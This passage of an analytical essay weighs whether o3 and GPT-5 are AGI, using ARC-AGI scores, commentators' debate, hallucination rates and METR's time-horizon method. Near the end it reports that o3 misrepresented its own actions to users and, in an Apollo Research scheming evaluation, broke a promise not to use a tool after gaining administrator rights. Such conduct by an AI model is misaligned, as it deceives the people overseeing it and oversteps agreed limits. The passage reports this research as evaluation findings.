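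His account of the mechanism, a search guided by an evaluator model, is weaker, as he admitted. He thought such a system could not run its chains of reasoning like computer code to see whether they work, because they are in ordinary language, and that the evaluator may be wrong about unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of reasoning that human experts had written and labelled. A month later, ARC Prize's own tests cast some doubt on this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without such labels, scored 14%, almost the same as the 15.8% of its sibling R1, which had them. ARC Prize concluded that human labelling is unnecessary in fields where a computer can check the answers.

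### Why he did not call it AGI

The first of Chollet's two reasons was that o3-preview still failed some very easy tasks. ARC Prize described the 9% of public tasks that it could not solve at any budget as "straightforward for humans". If the model had a slightly weaker version of human ability, it should have failed mostly on tasks that people find hard. Chollet took the easy failures as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence.

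Three months before ARC-AGI-2 was released, early data suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it, even with the large compute budget, while a smart person with no training would still score more than 95%.

His test for AGI has no pass mark, which is how he could praise the score so highly and still deny that o3 was AGI. He wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when creating tasks "that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". By this test, AGI has not arrived as long as somebody can produce one such set of tasks. Solving ARC-AGI-1 removes one set, and he was already preparing another.

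The test has an advantage over OpenAI's levels because anyone can apply it. A person who thinks a model is not AGI can write some puzzles, try them on the model and on a few people, and publish the results. The test also fits the ordinary idea of general intelligence, since a system that cannot do what almost everybody can lacks part of that intelligence.

Chollet's test also has awkward features. Benchmark designers look for whatever current models do worst, so a very low score on a new set of puzzles shows that a weakness exists, but not how much it matters outside the puzzles. A model could do most office work better than people and still fail the test because of some odd gap in how it handles shapes. Defenders of the charter definition, which is about economically valuable work, would not care much about that gap. The test's default answer is also "no", and it changes to "yes" only if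 benchmark designers try hard and fail, which is difficult to establish at any given time. And the test needs an agreed meaning of "easy for regular humans", which the human results on ARC-AGI-2 made harder to define.

### How ARC-AGI-2 resists the old methods

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Work on it began in late 2021, long before o3, but the designers also drew on what they had learned from the failures of recent reasoning models. It keeps the first version's format of coloured grids, worked examples and two attempts.

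The designers dealt with brute force by removing from the evaluation sets every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. They then made the rules more complicated, so that trying out simple transformations one after another would rarely work. Chollet and colleagues describe four kinds of difficulty:

- *Several rules at once.* In one task the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each of them into a hole of the same shape.
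- *Steps that depend on earlier steps.* The solver places objects one by one, and the position of each depends on where the previous one went.
- *Rules that depend on context.* The solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, but the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes left or right.
- *Symbols that the task itself defines.* Small rectangles with holes serve as a key, so that a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

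The falling-cells task above needs one rule. An ARC-AGI-2 version might have the cells fall or rise depending on the colour of the border, and change colour according to a key in the corner. A person would still solve it, but would have to think. The human testers took 2.7 minutes per task on average, though the later *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a figure of about five minutes.

The new version also fixed some weaknesses in the measurement. ARC Prize had used the same 100 private tasks in four contests and given entrants an estimated 10,000 scores on them, each of which leaked a little information about the hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has new evaluation sets of 120 tasks. People's average success differs by at most one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets, by design, which makes a public score much easier to compare with a hidden one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* also announces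 that every later score will be reported with its cost, on the grounds that finding a solution by exhaustive search is not intelligence.

### Released o3 and GPT-5 on both tests

OpenAI released o3 three weeks after ARC-AGI-2 came out, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) followed within a week. Developers can set the released o3 to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how long it works before answering. The table also includes o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation, and GPT-5, whose scores come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* (August 2025).

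| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-pro, low effort | 23.3% | 0.9% | not given |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| Released o3, high effort | too few answers | too few answers | not given |
| GPT-5, high effort | 65.7% | 9.9% | $0.73 |

The 3.0% comes from Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 paper. ARC Prize's April post gave 2.9%, and the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* noted that the leaderboard score had risen by a tenth of a point. A score of about 3% on a set of 120 tasks amounts to three or four solved puzzles.

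At high effort, the released o3 failed to answer or ran out of time on most tasks. It answered 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 82% of them correctly, and 15 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, 6% of them correctly. ARC Prize warned against using these numbers. The earliest answers were the most accurate, and weaker models also tended to fail the tasks o3 didn't answer, so the 37 were probably the easy ones. If ARC Prize had counted the missing answers as wrong, as it did for the seven tasks o3 didn't answer at medium effort, the 82% would have been about 30%.

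Scores under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 are nearly meaningless for ranking models. Chollet and colleagues attribute them to noise and accidental pattern matches. In their table, released o3 at medium effort ties at 3.0% with o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that scores almost twenty points lower on ARC-AGI-1. Icecuber, which dates from 2020, gets 1.6%. In April 2025, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive tool. Critics would soon cite the 3% against the claim that o3 was AGI. The score is good evidence that o3 could not do these puzzles, but it doesn't show how o3 compared with its rivals.

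GPT-5 was the first of the three models to score clearly above the noise on ARC-AGI-2, solving about one task in ten. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did better on both tests at the time, scoring roughly 16% on ARC-AGI-2 at three to five times the cost, and about 68% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 was still ten points below what o3-preview had scored with 6 samples eight months earlier. But it cost $0.51 per task, about a fiftieth of the current estimate for that run, which is a large improvement for Chollet, who defines intelligence by efficiency. Puzzles of the ARC type also count towards the AGI Score, on which GPT-5 got 57%.

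### Why the score fell from 87.5% to 3%

The 87.5% and 3% scores, which people often quote as two results for "o3", came from different puzzles and different models, with different amounts of computation and training on ARC puzzles. Some of these effects can be separated using ARC Prize's numbers.

Harder puzzles account for most of the fall. Released o3 at medium effort scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The model, training and effort setting were the same in both tests, so the fifty-point drop comes from the tasks. In March 2025 Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* estimated the ARC-AGI-2 score of "o3-low" at 4%. This must mean o3-preview on its small budget, since OpenAI had not yet released the other o3. That model had solved three quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so it too apparently did much worse on the new ones, even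 with its ARC training and 6 samples.

The effects of the other changes are visible only on ARC-AGI-1, where the tasks stayed the same. The score there fell from 75.7% for o3-preview with 6 samples to 53% for released o3 at medium effort and 41% at low effort. Released o3 was a different model. According to OpenAI, it used less test-time compute than o3-preview and was not trained directly on ARC-AGI. OpenAI had also added image processing and tuned the model for chat and other products.

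Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each of these differences lowered the score. ARC Prize had no version of o3-preview without the ARC training, so it could not isolate the effect of that training. The released o3 had probably also seen ARC puzzles in training, because the public ones are all over the internet.

Going from 6 samples to 1,024, a little over seven doublings, gained twelve points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At the same rate, cutting the number from 6 to 1 would lower the score by roughly four points, far less than the 23-point gap. The rate may well be steeper at the low end, but it seems unlikely that fewer samples explain most of the difference. That leaves the amount of work within each attempt, the ARC training and the change of model.

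On ARC-AGI-2 all of these differences shrink to about a point, because both versions of o3 score near zero. Comparing 87.5% with 3% therefore somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two tests. The 87.5% came from a run that cost thousands of dollars per task on a model that no customer could use, while the 3% came from a run that cost $2.52 per task on the released model. The fair comparison for released o3 is 53% against 3%, which is still a very large drop on puzzles meant to require only concepts that young children have.

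### Two human scores for ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 on 407 people in San Diego. They worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. They came from many professions, and their performance had no clear relationship with their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

Human performance has been summarized as both 60%, the average test-taker's score, and 100%, because at least two people solved each task within two attempts. The Decoder reported both figures but attributed the 100% to a panel of ten experts, when the testers were members of the public.

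The 60% human average is lower than it might have been, because ARC Prize counted any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so people who then skipped the task failed it. They had a reason to skip tasks, since they earned $5 for each one they solved and had limited time. The average also depends on how attempts are counted. Chollet and colleagues report that 62% of all attempts in the sessions succeeded, including attempts at tasks that ARC Prize later dropped. In their summary of the finished test, they give 66% for attempts at single test grids and 75% when they average by task.

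The 100% human score follows from how ARC Prize chose the tasks. About nine or ten people tried each one, and ARC Prize kept only those solved by at least "two people in two attempts or less", according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. The score supports Chollet's claim that the puzzles are within human reach, because it shows that people can solve them without special knowledge, but it doesn't show that any one person could solve all of them. An AI system must solve every task by itself to match the 100%, so on each puzzle it is compared with the two most successful people out of about ten.

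o3's 3% is far below both the average human score of 60% and the panel's 100%, and so is GPT-5's 9.9%. The choice between the two human references matters only when a model scores between them. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, reported 75% for a system that used GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* presented this as the first result above the average human, although it did not come from ARC Prize's official semi-private test. Measured against the panel, the system was still 25 points short.

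A third of the attempts at the finished tasks failed, even though the testers could earn money by solving them. Most of these puzzles are easy for a motivated person with a few minutes to spare, but many are not easy for someone who approaches them as the crowd-workers and San Diego volunteers did. Chollet had predicted that a smart person would score over 95%, which may be right, but his test for AGI is about what is easy for a regular human.

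By late 2026 models were also close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified 90.4% in July for the Anthropic model of that name, and *GPT-5*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 96% as the best score by any model.

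## Commentators who called o3 AGI, and their critics

When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, some people immediately asked whether the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that Chollet answered with an unequivocal no, which he could support with ARC Prize's scores. The best-known "yes" came four months later from the economist Tyler Cowen, who cited no scores. He had asked the released model questions and read its answers.

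### Cowen's two posts

Cowen called o3 AGI on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released it, in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, a short post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He advised readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. By his reasoning, o3 qualifies if the answer is "not much". He dismissed benchmarks and instead borrowed Justice Potter Stewart's 1964 line about obscenity, "I know it when I see it", adding that he had now seen it.

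He also thought that AGI, however defined, is not much of a social event. He expected people to take a long time to learn to use it properly, and he did not expect securities prices to move significantly. He offered no evidence about economically valuable work, which OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI.

The next day, in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), Cowen suggested three questions for readers to try:

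- why the prose of the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño is so electrifying
- why early works by the Futurist painter David Burliuk sell for more than late ones
- how Donald Trump's trade policy will affect Knoxville, Tennessee

He claimed that human experts do worse on these questions, and that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. But he admitted that it gets some things wrong and that people can trick it, typically with questions that humans find quite simple. He didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

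Together, the posts imply a test in which one well-informed user asks open questions on any subject and judges the answers. No task has a minimum score, so a model can fail simple questions and still pass if it does well broadly. The standard for passing changed from the user's own expectation of AGI on 16 April to the performance of human experts on 17 April. Under the first standard, a user who never expected much of AGI could pass a model that experts easily beat.

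The three questions also suit a language model very well, because answering them takes wide reading and fluent explanation, and a reader cannot simply mark the answers right or wrong. Nobody could have checked the Knoxville forecast in April 2025. Cowen did have an outside comparison for the Burliuk question, but it came from one expert, a man he had talked to and described as being at the centre of the market for the painter's work.

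### An earlier claim about o1

Cowen was not the first to say that an OpenAI reasoning model had reached AGI. In December 2024, a few days after the full release of o1, Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on X that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI and that this was "even more clear with O1". Al-Sibai, who reported the post in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, noted that Kazemi claimed only that the model was "better than most humans at most tasks", not better than any human at any task.

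Kazemi's criterion is more definite than Cowen's. It compares the model with ordinary people, whereas Cowen's second post used experts, and it requires the model to do better on a majority of tasks. But Kazemi did not list the tasks. His claim about o1 is plausible if they are questions that someone can type and a model can answer in a minute or two, but o1 fails if they include jobs that take a person days, because its 50% time horizon is about 40 minutes.

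Al-Sibai objected that the definition was convenient and unconventional, since it rewards breadth even where the results are dubious, and that no AI could yet compete with human workers in any serious and general way. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), a blog post of 9 December, replied more patiently. It found the claim somewhat reasonable under Kazemi's definition but did not accept that definition, arguing that language models recombine what humans have produced, lack true understanding and are "brittle", meaning that they break when a user pushes them outside familiar territory. It suggested classing them as narrow AI with many purposes.

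Only the brittleness is relevant to Kazemi's criterion, which concerns how well a system performs, not how it works. A system that learned everything it knows from people might still outperform most of them at most tasks. Brittleness would matter if it made the model fail enough tasks, but neither Kazemi nor the blogger counted such failures.

### Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Cowen on 17 April in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Much of the essay is about Cowen's conduct, but it also contains several objections to his argument.

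One of Marcus's objections is that Cowen ignored every existing definition of AGI, including those of Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, whom Marcus credits with coining the term. Marcus summarises the classic idea as roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. Under that definition, o3 isn't AGI if there is even one kind of thinking that people can do and it can't, whereas Cowen's criterion allows many such failures. Cowen can therefore call o3 AGI by his own criterion without contradicting someone who says it isn't by the classic definition.

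Marcus also complained that Cowen never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. This objection is stronger because it applies even if one accepts judgement by use. According to Marcus, Cowen had two months earlier compared papers written by OpenAI's Deep Research tool to the work of a good PhD-level research assistant, and a reader of the April posts cannot tell what o3 added to that. Without a stated threshold, users can disagree about which model was the first to qualify, and Kazemi had thought AGI was already reached with o1.

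Colin Fraser, a persistent sceptic about language models, posted examples of o3's bad mathematics within minutes of its release. He then tested it more systematically on addition, and it got about 87% of the sums right. (Marcus describes the numbers as "largish two digit integers", probably meaning two integers with many digits.) Marcus compared this with the countless programs that would score 100%. The comparison shows that o3 was unreliable, but it is weak evidence about whether o3 had reached human level, since people adding long numbers in their heads also make mistakes. Marcus also didn't report whether o3 could run code during the test. The version in ChatGPT could, and a line of Python adds two integers perfectly.

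Marcus attributes such failures to language models being "pointillistic", meaning that they do well on questions close to many examples in their training data but often fail on questions that differ subtly from those examples. He predicted in November 2024 that o3 would be pointillistic too. Chollet held a similar view of ordinary language models but thought that o3 had partly overcome the limitation.

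### Whether AGI needs a body

Another reply of 17 April, New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), was friendlier. The blogger was willing to believe that o3's performance was spectacular, even after applying what he called the fanboy discount, and he did not care about the label either. But he had expected people to understand how language models work before anyone built AGI, and it troubled him that they still did not.

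He cited five predictions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had just published for the next decade. Brooks was not writing about o3 or Cowen, and only some of the predictions bear on the dispute. Brooks expected that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that the success of self-driving cars would depend on how often humans have to intervene. He thought that language models able to explain which data led to which outputs would be key to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid, and that developers would build mechanisms around the models to constrain them. He also expected small but important academic work on systems closer to real neurons, with no clear winner by 2036.

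All five could come true without making Cowen wrong. His criterion covers only questions and answers, so a machine can meet it without any physical ability. In the discussion, one commenter brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is comparatively easy for computers while perception and movement are hard. Another replied that physical skill is a separate problem from the intelligence needed for knowledge work on a computer. The New Savanna blogger agreed that the two are different but suspected a link. He guessed that no machine will make profound discoveries until it can operate comfortably in the physical world, though he admitted he couldn't quite say why.

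### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a middle position. Willison (2025), who runs a blog about language models, quoted its key passage on 20 April. In the essay itself, *On Jagged AGI*, Mollick first tries to show why someone might agree with Cowen. A little over a year earlier he had asked GPT-4 for marketing slogans for a cheese shop. He now gave o3 a longer request, in a single prompt, for a mail-order cheese shop:

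- think up 20 slogans, develop criteria and pick the best one
- build a financial and marketing plan, with an analysis of the competition
- generate a logo
- build a mock-up of a website that sells between five and ten suitable cheeses

o3 did all of it in under two minutes, searching the web and writing code along the way. Mollick stressed that his instructions were vague, so the model had to use common sense to fill them in. He did not report checking the financial plan.

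Mollick then gave o3 an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured child, saying the boy is the surgeon's own son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle catches people who assume that surgeons are men. In the altered version, nobody has died and the surgeon says they can operate on the boy, so there is nothing to explain. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick thought the classic riddle appeared so often in o3's training data that the model failed, at least initially, to deal with the new one.

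Some human readers made the same mistake. In the comments on Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, one reader admitted taking the altered riddle for a typing error, and another had suspected that Mollick had typed "can" for "can't". The riddle is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of a flaw that humans don't share. It still shows that o3 did not read the question carefully, which matters to anyone who relies on its answers.

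Mollick and his colleagues had coined the term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness, in which a model does things that would challenge an expert and then fails at something mundane. Asked whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, Mollick wrote, "Given the definitional problems, I really don't know". He explained that people agree AGI has to do with human-level tasks, but not on whether that means average or expert humans, or on how many and which kinds of tasks. He proposed "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that they often need a human expert to work out where they can be trusted. Mollick's essay is less negative than Marcus's report that he quickly acknowledged o3 was not really AGI, or was at best a jagged form of it.

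"Jagged AGI" describes o3 better than a plain "yes" or "no", but it is a loose criterion because "enough areas" has no number attached. Mollick conceded that calculators are also superhuman at some things and useless at others, but he treated o3 differently because it performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it had no specific training for. He also pointed out that a jagged model could one day beat humans at everything, even in its weak areas. Unevenness alone therefore does not rule out AGI. It matters whether a model's weakest abilities fall below human level, and some of o3's clearly did.

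### How often o3 made things up

OpenAI had measured one of these low points, hallucination, before the release. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI tested for hallucinations with SimpleQA, a set of four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, gives the share of correct answers and the share of hallucinated ones. For o1 on PersonQA, the two add up to only 63%, so they appear to be shares of all questions. The last column gives the remainder, which should be roughly how often the model gave no answer.

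| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | Released o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | Released o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3. Willison noted on 21 April that the result had drawn a lot of attention. OpenAI attributed it to o3 making more claims overall, and so more correct claims as well as more false ones, but said more research was needed to understand the cause.

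The figures only partly support this explanation. o3 guessed where o1 had held back, answering about 29 more questions in every hundred, of which it got 12 right and 17 wrong. Among the questions each model answered, the share of wrong answers rose from about 25% for o1 to 36% for o3.

These tests aim to provoke hallucinations, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. They also have no human baseline. A person asked about a stranger would usually say they didn't know, which o3 rarely did.

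Other evidence concerns what o3 told people about its own actions. On the day of the release, Transluce, a company that studies the reasoning of language models, published a long thread that Marcus said contained many examples of "hallucination and gaslighting". The examples show that this happened, but not how often. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found in one of its evaluations for OpenAI that o3 promised not to use a tool in exchange for administrator rights, and then used it. This shows what o3 could do under pressure more than what it usually did, because Apollo gave the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it, and o3 scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests overall.

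Cowen had conceded that o3 makes mistakes, so none of this contradicts his posts, but it is a problem for his method. A user who reads an answer about an unfamiliar painter cannot tell accurate claims from invented ones without looking them up, and both make the answer seem more impressive. Even an informed reader can miss an invented claim. According to Marcus, Cowen once posted, and later deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up. A criterion for AGI can also count fabrication explicitly, as the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues does.

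### Whether the 3% refutes Cowen

Less than a week after Cowen's posts, ARC Prize reported that the released version of o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and some critics took this as conclusive proof that he was wrong. They also assumed that a system which cannot solve such puzzles is not AGI, a premise Cowen never accepted. He had rejected benchmarks on 16 April and acknowledged on 17 April that o3 fails at things humans find simple. The 3% score is a striking example of such a failure.

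Critics can defend the premise independently. It follows from Chollet's definition of AGI, which requires a system to solve new problems, and from the classic definition that Marcus cites, because solving the puzzles is a cognitive task that people can do. Anyone who accepts either definition should conclude from the 3% score that o3 was not AGI. But that conclusion depends mostly on the definition, which Cowen disputes.

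The score weakens his claim that o3 beats humans "pretty much across the board", because the average volunteer easily beat it in at least one large area, abstract puzzles. It does not contradict his other phrase, "a vast array of topics and methods".

### Whether using a model can show that it is AGI

Cowen's method has some advantages over a benchmark. He asked his own questions, so the model is unlikely to have trained on the answers, and the questions were about things somebody wanted to know. His question about expectations also fairly challenges people who raise their standard after every advance, since answering it requires recalling what they would have called AGI a few years earlier.

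The sample is still biased. People ask a chatbot questions they think it can answer, on subjects they care about, in a form that takes a minute to read. They seldom ask it to add long numbers or solve coloured-grid puzzles. Suppose that 2% of a user's questions are of a kind that the model always gets wrong. After 50 questions, the user has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of having seen none of them. A user who has seen exactly one will put the model's success rate at 98%. A researcher whose test contains only such questions will report 0%, and both figures are accurate.

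Mollick and his co-authors found that test scores can change dramatically with the wording of the questions, so the way a single user words questions must also affect the answers.

Expectations are an even less reliable basis for judgment, because they differ from person to person. Given identical answers, someone who imagined AGI as an extremely well-read conversation partner would pass o3, while someone who imagined a colleague who learns the job over several months would fail it, and neither would be mistaken. The method would be more reliable if users wrote down their expectations beforehand, but Cowen's two posts contain no record of his.

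In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a person also asks the questions, but does not know which answers come from the machine, whereas Cowen knew he was questioning o3. Having Burliuk dealers and o3 answer the same questions, and other specialists grade the unlabelled answers, would have tested his claim about experts far better than his own reading of o3's answers could.

The Turing test has become part of the argument that AGI has arrived. In a later Comment in the journal *Nature*, four academics at the University of California San Diego, from the humanities, social sciences and data science, argued that it already has. Johnson, who described their argument for the university, presented AGI's arrival as the future that Turing had asked about. Mollick accepted a paper's finding that AI now passes the test, but thought that nobody really knows what that means.

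Cowen no longer talks of an AGI day. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July 2026, Cowen (2026) said he was not convinced the concept of AGI is well defined. He accepted that very powerful AI exists, but called it "a continuum rather than a discrete point". He still thought that AI systems are better than intellectuals like him "at knowing things", and added that one doesn't have to talk about AGI to see this.

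## METR's time horizons for o1, o3 and GPT-5

Mollick was impressed that o3 could plan a mail-order cheese shop in under two minutes, but nobody timed a person doing the same job. METR starts from such timings because it expresses a model's 50% time horizon in skilled people's working time.

METR reported on o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released each of them, so it must have tested them beforehand. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists these evaluations, and a later one of o1, as partnerships with the developer. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and applied it to models that were already out, including o1, which got about 40 minutes. It published horizons for o3 and GPT-5 on the day they were released.

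### From timings to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets:

- 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take between a minute and 30 hours
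- seven machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours

A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs about thirty times faster.

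METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to find out how long the tasks take. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Its own employees timed the very short tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, not two and a half. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

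Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and see the results, and has it attempt each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, gives six. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the success threshold at a level that represents human performance.

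Some tasks come in families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one will often solve the others. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A task from a family of four counts half as much as a standalone task.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. It gives the probability *p* that the model succeeds at a task that takes people a time *t*:

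p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For each model, METR chooses the *h* and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of log *h* − log *t*. It depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so going from ten minutes to twenty lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

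The curve also gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

### GPT-5's curve

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. These two figures determine the curve's slope, β. Since 26 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), β is ln 4 / ln(137/26), or about 0.83. Doubling the task length therefore divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. The curve predicts the following success rates.

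| Length of the task for a skilled person | Predicted success rate of GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person a full working day, and it should fail a third of those that take an hour. The table can therefore be used to support both praise and criticism of the model.

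The success rates are averages over different tasks, and GPT-5 does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. The curve predicts a 59% success rate on tasks that take people 90 minutes and 44% on those that take three hours. Among tasks in this range, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

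*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's data, the range in which the horizons of 2025's leading models fell. Each of GPT-5's thirds can therefore have contained at most about five tasks. The post also noted that each task's topic is public, so an AI company could improve its horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without intending to. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared horizons with and without the tasks whose full text is public, and found that most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but this comparison cannot rule out training on similar tasks.

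GPT-5's 80% horizon is less trustworthy than its 50% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect its shape at the short end. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, warned that a model can get better at tasks it usually fails and end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The curve flattens to fit the new successes, so it drops below 80% sooner.

This affects the 50% horizon too. METR once altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, so that it appeared to succeed at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

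*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalysed METR's data. It let the difficulty of a task for AI vary freely with the time the task takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale, as METR did. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 50% horizons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 are all above the flat stretch, so the differences between them should roughly reflect differences in ability. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes is inside the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way.

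### Why the figures changed

In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The table shows the horizons of o3 and GPT-5 in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |

Neither model had changed. METR had added 73 HCAST tasks. It had also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

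METR tested o3 on both sets of tasks with both programs, so the effect of the tasks can be separated from that of the program. On the old tasks, the switch to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78. On the new tasks, the two programs gave 116 and 119 minutes. The rise in o3's figure therefore came from the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a rigid rule for selecting them. The current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3.

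These values all fall within the interval that METR originally gave for o3. METR calculates such an interval by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and model runs, fitting a new curve to each of thousands of samples, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. GPT-5's interval is about two to eight hours. METR stressed that people should take these error bars literally, and wrote that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

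The order of the models is more certain than any one model's time horizon. If the test happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, so the errors tend to go in the same direction. GPT-5 did better than o3 on both versions of the test, but the size of its lead is less clear. Its horizon was about 1.5 times as long as o3's on the old tasks and almost 1.8 times as long on the new ones.

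The intervals don't account for errors in the human times. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The researchers' estimates matter most for long tasks, because people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Some of the longest tasks were probably rated so long because someone overestimated them, which would make the horizons of the best models too long.

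METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026. The program had penalized large values of β, a common way to stop a statistical model from following noise too closely, and this made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% at too long a task length. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The 121 and 214 minutes in the table are January estimates, so they still contain the mistake. With the full 20% cut, GPT-5's horizon would be about 171 minutes, still longer than the 137 METR first published.

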